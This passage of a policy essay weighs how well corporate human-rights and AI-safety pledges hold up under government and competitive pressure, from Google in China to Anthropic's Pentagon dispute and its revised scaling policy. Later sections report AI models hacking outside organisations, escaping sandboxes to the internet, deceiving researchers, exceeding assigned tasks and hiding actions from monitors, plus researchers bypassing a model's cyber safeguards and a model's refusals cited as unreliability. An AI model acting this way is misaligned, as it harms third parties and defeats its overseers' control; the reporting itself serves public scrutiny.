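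As a GNI member, Google was supposed to assess such a plan in advance. According to the Intercept, members of Google's privacy and security teams reviewed Dragonfly, but executives shut some of them out of key meetings. Work largely stopped at the end of 2018 after the privacy team objected to the use of search data from a Chinese website that Google owned. In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated the project, and Google passed its next GNI assessment. Internal reviewers helped to stop Dragonfly, but it is doubtful that they would have succeeded without the leak.

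### Facebook in Vietnam

In early 2020 Vietnam's state-owned telecommunications companies took Facebook's local servers offline. For about seven weeks the service was so slow that people sometimes couldn't use it. Reuters reported in April that the servers came back after Facebook agreed to restrict many more posts that the government considered "anti-state". Facebook said it wanted to keep its services available to millions of people in Vietnam. It had around 60 million users there and reportedly earned almost $1 billion a year from them.

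Facebook's transparency report shows that it restricted 77 items under Vietnamese law in the second half of 2019 and 834 in the first half of 2020. It hid them only from users in Vietnam, but that still keeps a local dissident's restricted posts from reaching her neighbours.

The government asked for more in August. This time Facebook refused, despite renewed threats to shut it down, and Vietnam didn't carry them out. A complete block would have angered millions of people and the small businesses that sold through the site, so Facebook may have judged the second threat less credible than the first. But the refusal only limited further concessions, and Vietnamese officials have since claimed that Facebook complies with more than 90% of their requests.

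### The Navalny voting app in Russia

Russia held parliamentary elections from 17 to 19 September 2021. The imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny and his allies had built an app that showed voters the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party in each district. A Moscow court had declared Navalny's organisations extremist in June, which gave officials a legal basis for demanding that Apple and Google remove the app from their stores.

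Both companies resisted for several weeks, then removed the app on the first day of voting. The Washington Post later reported that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents found her there. A representative of Apple faced a similar threat.

Revenue does not explain this decision, and few people would want a company to keep a pledge by letting an employee go to prison. The companies should have protected her earlier, when they decided which staff to employ in Russia and what those employees could be held responsible for. A law Russia passed in July 2021 made such threats easier by requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices.

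### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The army ordered operators to block websites and shut down mobile internet. Telenor obeyed but published the orders, with its objections, until mid-February, when it announced that it could no longer publish them. The army also wanted operators to switch on equipment for listening to calls and reading messages.

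Telenor announced in July that it would sell the business to the Lebanese company M1 Group for $105 million. It had already written off the business's full value of about $780 million, and it later said that using the surveillance equipment could have violated European sanctions. The regime wanted a local partner in the deal, and when the sale closed in March 2022, a Myanmar company whose owner had ties to the army took majority control.

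After the sale, Telenor no longer had to spy on its customers in Myanmar, but their call records went to the new owner. Hundreds of civil-society groups in the country had complained about this risk beforehand. Telenor argued that staying would have endangered its employees and that deleting the records would have broken local law. A company that leaves a country can avoid taking part in abuses while its customers become less safe. The damage was partly avoidable, because a company that keeps fewer records has less to hand over when a new government or owner arrives.

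### What GNI membership changed

Google, Facebook and Telenor were all GNI members when they faced these demands. Apple has never joined.

| Case | GNI member? | Steps that GNI encourages | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves China, 2010 | Yes | Public refusal to censor | Uncensored results from Hong Kong, which China then filtered |
| Dragonfly, 2017–2018 | Yes | Internal review, though executives reportedly limited it | No censored app |
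| Facebook in Vietnam, 2020 | Yes | Restrictions only in Vietnam; published totals; refusal of a second demand | A working service with much more censorship |
| Navalny app, 2021 | Google yes, Apple no | Several weeks of resistance | No new downloads during the vote |
| Telenor in Myanmar, 2021–2022 | Yes | Published orders until it could no longer do so | Records held by an owner with army ties |

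The Russian case is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Two companies, only one of them a GNI member, faced the same demand and similar threats to their staff, and both gave in on the same day. One case can't show that membership never matters, but GNI's procedures seem to have made no difference once agents threatened staff.

Voluntary pledges are more useful for ordinary demands. A company that insists on a written order and reads it narrowly can protect many users without risking a ban, because an official who sent a careless request often won't pursue it. Publishing the number of demands also helps outsiders notice when demands change, as it did in Vietnam. Google started publishing these figures in April 2010, a month after its move to Hong Kong, but gave none for China because Chinese officials treated the demands as state secrets.

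Courts can make open refusal much safer. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a gunman who took part in an attack in San Bernardino, California. Apple could challenge the order without fearing for its staff, and the FBI dropped the case in March after it found another way to unlock the phone.

### Limits on military use that OpenAI and Google dropped

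Two AI developers dropped limits on government use before anyone is known to have threatened them. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, which the Intercept noticed two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already developing with a Pentagon research agency. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

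Google's limits came from a staff protest. In 2018 about 4,000 employees objected to Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed both promises. It still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

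A government can evidently weaken a pledge just by being an attractive customer. Google also cited global competition over AI, so pressure from rivals was a separate reason for its decision. But a competitor's military contracts are tempting only because a government pays for them.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic kept two such limits and lost a Pentagon contract worth about $200 million as a result. The US military began using its Claude models in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

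On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the ban covered even business unrelated to the military. The government could simply have found another supplier, and it normally reserves the supply-chain-risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

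OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement during the dispute. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes the reaction, which included a "Cancel ChatGPT" campaign, new interest in Claude and the resignation of OpenAI's head of robotics. Sam Altman admitted that the move had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Customers and staff can therefore reward a company for refusing a government, but nobody has shown that the reward came close to what Anthropic stood to lose.

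The government argued in court that Anthropic could in theory change or disable its models during a military operation. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for its views. Groups that rarely agree supported the company, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, which joined a brief led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026).

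Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of one case. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. The court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

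The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. The table draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The designation under a defence statute, and related measures by other agencies | The designation under a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
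| Who can create a "supply chain risk" under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent ban on the government's measures | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. But the Pentagon could not turn a contract dispute into a campaign against Anthropic's other business. The appeals court's ruling has a narrower effect because it covers only Pentagon contracts, but it is more worrying for anyone who wants developers to limit how governments use AI.

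The majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

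The majority is right that a commander can't rely on software that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and that elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. These are reasons to choose another supplier, but they don't explain why contractors should also have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, particularly when the dispute concerned two uses that Anthropic had openly ruled out.

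The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that agencies could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. If so, keeping a pledge about government use could get a company excluded.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

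The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. He also confirmed that the military wasn't using Claude for the purposes Anthropic had refused.

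### What the refusal cost

Anthropic claims that the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed a figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and the shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A developer with a large commercial business can evidently survive a fight with its own government, but a smaller one that depended on defence contractors might not.

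Anthropic kept its terms when it expected to lose a contract worth about $200 million, and it still kept them when its possible losses grew to several times that amount. This is a counterexample to the view that companies drop their promises as soon as keeping them becomes expensive. The decision doesn't prove that Anthropic's executives ignored money, since they may have thought that giving in would lose them the trust of customers and researchers. But OpenAI and Google moved much further from their earlier positions under much milder pressure.

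The next developer to face such a demand will know what happened to Anthropic. Before 2026 it might have expected refusing the Pentagon to cost it one contract. Now it must also consider that its other customers may need to remove its models. Suppose a developer values its limits on military use at $500 million, counting staff loyalty and reputation. It would refuse if it expected to lose only a $200 million contract. If it also saw a 20% chance of a designation that would cost $3 billion, the expected cost of refusing would rise to $800 million, and it would accept the Pentagon's terms, weakening its pledge even though the government had never threatened it.

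The refusal also didn't stop the military from using Claude for other purposes. The Pentagon used the models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Freedom Bunker. A government can also move surveillance to another supplier when one company refuses to support it, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do after Microsoft cut it off.

### The June order to restrict two models

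In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic in the other direction. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

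Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no written details and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a clear and fair procedure.

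Anthropic resumed general access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. The company tested eight models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the order removed very little danger, but they come from the company that most wanted it lifted.

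Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. The government got some real safety work from the company within weeks. No framework or outside assessment has taken a frontier model offline so quickly. Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so the order was much more effective than asking.

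Critics disagreed about the government's motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball couldn't tell whether it was that or an extreme concern for national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

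In both disputes, the government objected to a private company deciding the limits on AI use, though it wanted fewer limits on its own use and more on foreigners' use.

### How a company could judge such demands

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has started to apply its experience to AI. In October 2025 it published the *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, which covers five ways governments intervene: binding rules, softer guidance, investment, purchasing and informal influence. GNI advises companies to check whether a government's demand is lawful, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate, and to challenge or limit demands that fail these tests. In a separate version for safety staff, it advises companies to involve those staff, since a government's demand can also affect how safe a model is.

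The June order had a legitimate aim, which was to stop cyberattacks. But it was probably unnecessary if weaker public models could do the same things, and hard to call proportionate when it barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Under GNI's approach, Anthropic would comply, object publicly and negotiate a narrower order, which is roughly what it did.

The approach is harder to apply to purchasing. A customer may refuse a supplier's terms for almost any reason, so the Pentagon didn't have to prove that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose. GNI's questions become useful only when the government also punishes the supplier. The brief improves on rules written for police requests by including purchasing among government interventions, but a company can't narrow a contract that the customer declines to sign.

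### Which AI pledges are most exposed

Pledges that limit how governments use AI are the most exposed to government pressure. Unlike most pledges, they get a company into trouble mainly when it keeps them. The government wants exactly what the company has promised to withhold, and it knows immediately when the company refuses. If the company gives in, the public may never find out, because much of the work is secret.

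Limits on dangerous development are less exposed to this kind of pressure. A government has little reason to want a developer to skip testing whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, since its own citizens could die. It may even demand more caution than the developer would choose. This could change if officials came to believe a delay would give China a military advantage. So far, no AI developer has publicly reported a government order to drop a danger threshold or release a model that the developer's own framework ruled out.

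The two kinds of pledge overlap where safety training makes a model refuse a request. A developer might promise that its models will never help design a pathogen, then sell a model to a defence laboratory that studies pathogens. If the laboratory complains, officials could cite the refusal as evidence of unreliability, much as the appeals court did with Claude. Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on exceptions for named laboratories and having an outside evaluator check that nobody else gets them.

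No such technical arrangement will resolve a conflict over limits on surveillance and weapons, because the pledge forbids the use the government wants. Most developers that want government business will probably write these limits loosely enough to avoid a confrontation, as OpenAI and Google did. A few may hold out like Anthropic. A full-court ruling in Anthropic's favour would make holding out easier, and a law that stopped agencies from punishing suppliers for their published terms would help even more.

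## What happens when competitors do not keep the same promise

A government that wants a company to break its pledge has to make a demand, which the company can negotiate, challenge in court or publish. Competitors can put pressure on the company without asking for anything. A developer that holds back a finished model may lose customers to a competitor that has never mentioned the pledge. The size of the loss depends on things the developer can't see, such as how close the competitor is to finishing its own model, so executives can easily overestimate the loss or use it as an excuse to break the pledge.

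### Large companies outside GNI

For GNI's first four and a half years, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the only large internet companies in it. Facebook joined in May 2013. Apple, Amazon, Twitter and the big Chinese platforms stayed outside. Even so, members don't seem to have said publicly that this cost them business.

That is probably because most of what GNI asks for has little effect on sales. An email provider loses hardly any customers by reviewing police requests carefully, and some customers prefer a provider that does. Apple made privacy a large part of its advertising without joining GNI.

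When a company took a more drastic step, its competitors stood to gain. Baidu was in that position when Google left China, and Amazon was when Microsoft cut off Unit 8200. GNI membership didn't make other companies follow. Microsoft kept running a censored version of Bing in China after Google left, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin publicly criticised it for this. Both companies later passed their GNI assessments, because members promise to make an effort and don't promise to leave a market together.

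The human-rights record therefore contains few tests of whether a pledge survives competition. AI developers have already produced several.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers at an AI company need the same scarce chips as the teams that build its products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

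*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, instead of that share, the team received computing time from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

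Nobody had told the team how OpenAI would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Waiting until the fourth year would have made the promise very easy to keep. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of what the company had by then. OpenAI could also have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver, but the team that was supposed to receive the computing power no longer exists. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

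Competition was probably not the only reason for the shortage. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost influence when Altman returned. Another source said it had started earlier. Whatever the reason, a promise of resources needs to specify a unit and a yearly schedule, or the company can fall far behind before anyone can prove it.

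### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further and promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced too fast for it to follow its own safety procedures.

Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide straight away, the company would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

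However, that version already included a footnote under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The same version also narrowed the security standard in the month Anthropic first applied it, so that the standard no longer required protection against employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that theft by these employees was not the main danger from the models concerned.

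Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The table below follows the July 2026 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last two rows are cases in which Anthropic does not promise to delay.

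| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their level of safety, and to delay if necessary |
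| At least one competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | To use its best judgement |

These promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't trigger them, however far ahead Anthropic was. For weapons of that kind, Anthropic separately promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it adopted in May 2025, whatever its competitors do.

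The first row also limits any delay to the length of the lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its competitors and needs six months to make a model safe. After perhaps three months it would no longer have a significant lead, and it could end the delay with the safety work half finished.

### The reasons for the change and the criticism of it

Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that a stronger model was available before they ended. Meanwhile, the US government had turned from safety towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards that future models would need were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example,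 describes the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought that this would defeat their purpose.

According to the policy, if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that pauses loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" when it explained the change to Business Insider.

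In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic didn't break the policy's rules, because every version allowed it to change the text if it published the change. But anyone who had relied on the promise to pause lost as much as if Anthropic had broken the rules. Its argument about competition is reasonable, but the timing weakens it. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose.

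Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing the company to build better filters for dangerous requests, and says that the burden of meeting the 2025 safeguards was reasonable. This is close to what pessimists would predict, which is that a developer will keep a promise while the burden is manageable and rewrite it when the burden is about to grow.

The new version makes the competitive excuse somewhat harder to use. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to publish what it knows about those competitors and how this affected its decision. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on safety policy, both have to approve. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that adds little because a company with no policy could do the same.

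### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had written a similar exception ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. When OpenAI announced the clause, it set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
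- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of parts of the framework, including this clause. The second condition makes the clause better than a quiet change of policy, because outsiders would know if OpenAI used it. OpenAI is not known to have used it.

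The other conditions are weaker than they look, because a promise to be safer than one competitor is easy to keep if that competitor does almost nothing about safety. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for them all.

A different problem with the condition on overall risk is that many small increases add up. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 5% yearly chance of disaster, and each further developer that weakens its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could truthfully say that its addition was small compared with the existing danger, but if ten developers did this, the risk would double to 10%. The same objection applies to Anthropic's reasoning about its own share of the risk.

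### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, although a reader of these clauses early that year might have expected developers to continue all their work while competitors were close behind.

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at this level until the company has specified good enough safeguards. This is the best candidate for a case where a written pledge stopped a developer's work.

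But OpenAI had discovered less than three weeks earlier that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and adopted new security measures after that attack. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The framework's effect is difficult to separate from the incident's, since both concerned models that were too good at hacking. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

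Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several ways out, some through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

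In late September OpenAI also dropped a model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

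### What caused the restraint and how long it lasted

| Restraint | Most likely cause | Length | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | The Hugging Face incident, and perhaps the framework's Critical level | About two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Stronger security |
| Anthropic's pause | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days | No live internet access during frontier training |
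| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Permanent for that model; a successor came out on 17 November | Stricter evidence of good behaviour before release |

No regulator is known to have ordered any of these steps, whereas the June order took Fable 5 offline. Customers probably influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, even if none of them asked for it, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is hard to sell to businesses.

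The delays were real but fairly short. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have had it two and a half to seven weeks before its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The September pause took up about 15% of the 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also had other products to sell in the meantime. By late October it had given paying users GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, but OpenAI was now selling a cheaper model with a level of danger that had recently contributed to a halt.

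Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and claimed the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. Both companies had said in September that it would make sense to slow down, but each stopped and started on its own schedule.

Some of the changes have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use of them that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI admitted that these requirements slow releases. Outsiders can't yet confirm all of this. METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including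 one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These events count against the view that a developer will never slow down while competitors keep going. They are weaker evidence that pledges work, because an incident or a bad test result came first in every case. The pessimists' view, that a developer compares what it would lose by keeping a pledge with what it would lose by breaking it, can explain most of them. After July, reporters and outside reviewers were watching OpenAI closely, so it could expect them to notice another break-in, and a second disaster would have hurt it far more than losing 11 days of training. The harder test will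 come when only the developer knows about a dangerous result, outsiders are paying little attention, and a competitor is about to release something better.

### Why a conditional pledge can be more credible

A company's promise is easier to believe if it applies only when competitors do the same, because keeping it then requires less of the company. Suppose that delaying a dangerous model costs a developer $100 million if its competitors also delay, but $1 billion if they release theirs and take its customers. Breaking the promise carries a 60% chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $300 million. Delaying is therefore less expensive than breaking the promise only if competitors also delay.

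If the developer had promised to delay whatever its competitors did, it would keep its word when they also held back, because delaying would cost $100 million and breaking the promise would cost $300 million. It would break its word when they didn't hold back. If it had promised to delay only when its competitors did, it would keep its word whenever the promise applied. Competitors could then rely on it, and a developer that knows others will follow has a better reason to go first.

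An absolute promise can also mislead people. Governments might have planned on Anthropic stopping at a dangerous threshold, but the company now says it probably couldn't do so alone. They are better off learning this from a published policy than during a crisis.

### Why it may bind nobody

Two developers can both keep a conditional promise without either slowing down. If each promises to delay when it has strong evidence that the other is delaying, both can release dangerous models and truthfully report that the condition was never met. The promise helps only if one developer delays first or both agree on a date.

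Evidence is also hard to get, because developers keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Suppose a developer has four competitors, each with a 90% chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is about 66%. But if a careful company can prove it only 70% of the time, the chance that all four are careful and can prove it falls to about 16%. In most cases where all four deserved its trust, the developer would still have no duty to delay. More competitors make this worse, as does a rule that treats missing evidence as a reason to continue.

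Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead avoids some of this problem, since it doesn't require anyone else to act. But the promise applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and such evidence is rare when companies overtake one another every few weeks. Anthropic also judges the evidence on its own, and it has a strong interest in finding that a competitor is close.

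Developers could improve such pledges by reversing the default, so that a company delays release for a fixed period, say 60 days, unless it can show that a named competitor has released a comparable model without adequate safeguards. An outside evaluator could check that claim. A mistaken delay would then last at most two months, and a company could not use a rumour about a competitor as an excuse to skip the delay.

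METR is unusually well placed to help because it has people working inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's assessors. If both companies agreed, it could tell each whether the other had met a shared standard without revealing how. The companies would need legal advice first, since competitors that coordinate release dates can get into trouble under competition law. The arrangement would also leave out Google, xAI and the Chinese developers. Under the current wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, one careless company could be enough to release both from their promises.

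## Whether voluntary pledges lead to binding law or delay it

A law could bind the careless competitor whose conduct now releases Anthropic and OpenAI from their conditional promises. Defenders of pledges think that companies' promises bring such a law closer, because legislators can copy what companies have already tried. Pessimists think that companies use their promises to argue that nobody needs to legislate. The two views make different predictions:

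| | If pledges prepare law | If pledges delay law |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Laws follow within a few years, soonest where companies have tried most | Bills stall while a pledge looks promising and move after a disaster or an obvious failure |
| Content | Legislators copy the pledge and add what it lacked, such as audits and penalties | Legislators copy the pledge and stop there, or exempt the companies that signed it |
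| Lobbying | Signatories want the same rules to bind their rivals | Signatories cite the pledge when they argue against a law |

Pledges could delay a law even if they mislead nobody. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model in which companies promise just enough to make a campaign for a law not worth its cost. Suppose a law would be worth $60 million to its supporters, and a campaign for it would cost $20 million and have a 50% chance of success. The campaign's expected gain is $30 million, so it is worthwhile. If companies deliver slightly more than a third of the law's benefit themselves, the law would add less than $40 million. The campaign's expected gain would then be less than its $20 million cost, and the supporters would give up.

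The supporters are still better off in this example, because they get just over $20 million for certain, whereas the campaign would have brought them $10 million on average after its cost. So a pledge that delays a law can do some good, as long as the company keeps it. Otherwise, the supporters have given up their campaign for nothing.

### The American bill that never passed

Representative Chris Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act in February 2006, the same month Congress questioned Yahoo and three other companies about China. The bill would have barred American internet companies from storing users' personal data in countries that restrict the internet. A House committee approved a version in October 2007, while Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were still negotiating with human-rights groups. The companies and groups launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) a year later, and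 the full House never voted on the bill.

Smith kept reintroducing the bill. His 2011 version relied more on disclosure and would have required internet companies listed in the United States to report on their human-rights policies. It would also have exempted companies that joined a body like GNI. The pessimists would expect this kind of clause, though a defender could call it a sensible reward for accepting outside assessment.

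The threat of a law probably helped to create GNI, and GNI then made a law look less urgent. But it is hard to conclude that GNI caused the bill to fail, because most bills in Congress fail and this one had a serious flaw. A company that couldn't store data in a country might have had to leave, taking away a service that dissidents used.

### Due diligence laws in France, Germany and the EU

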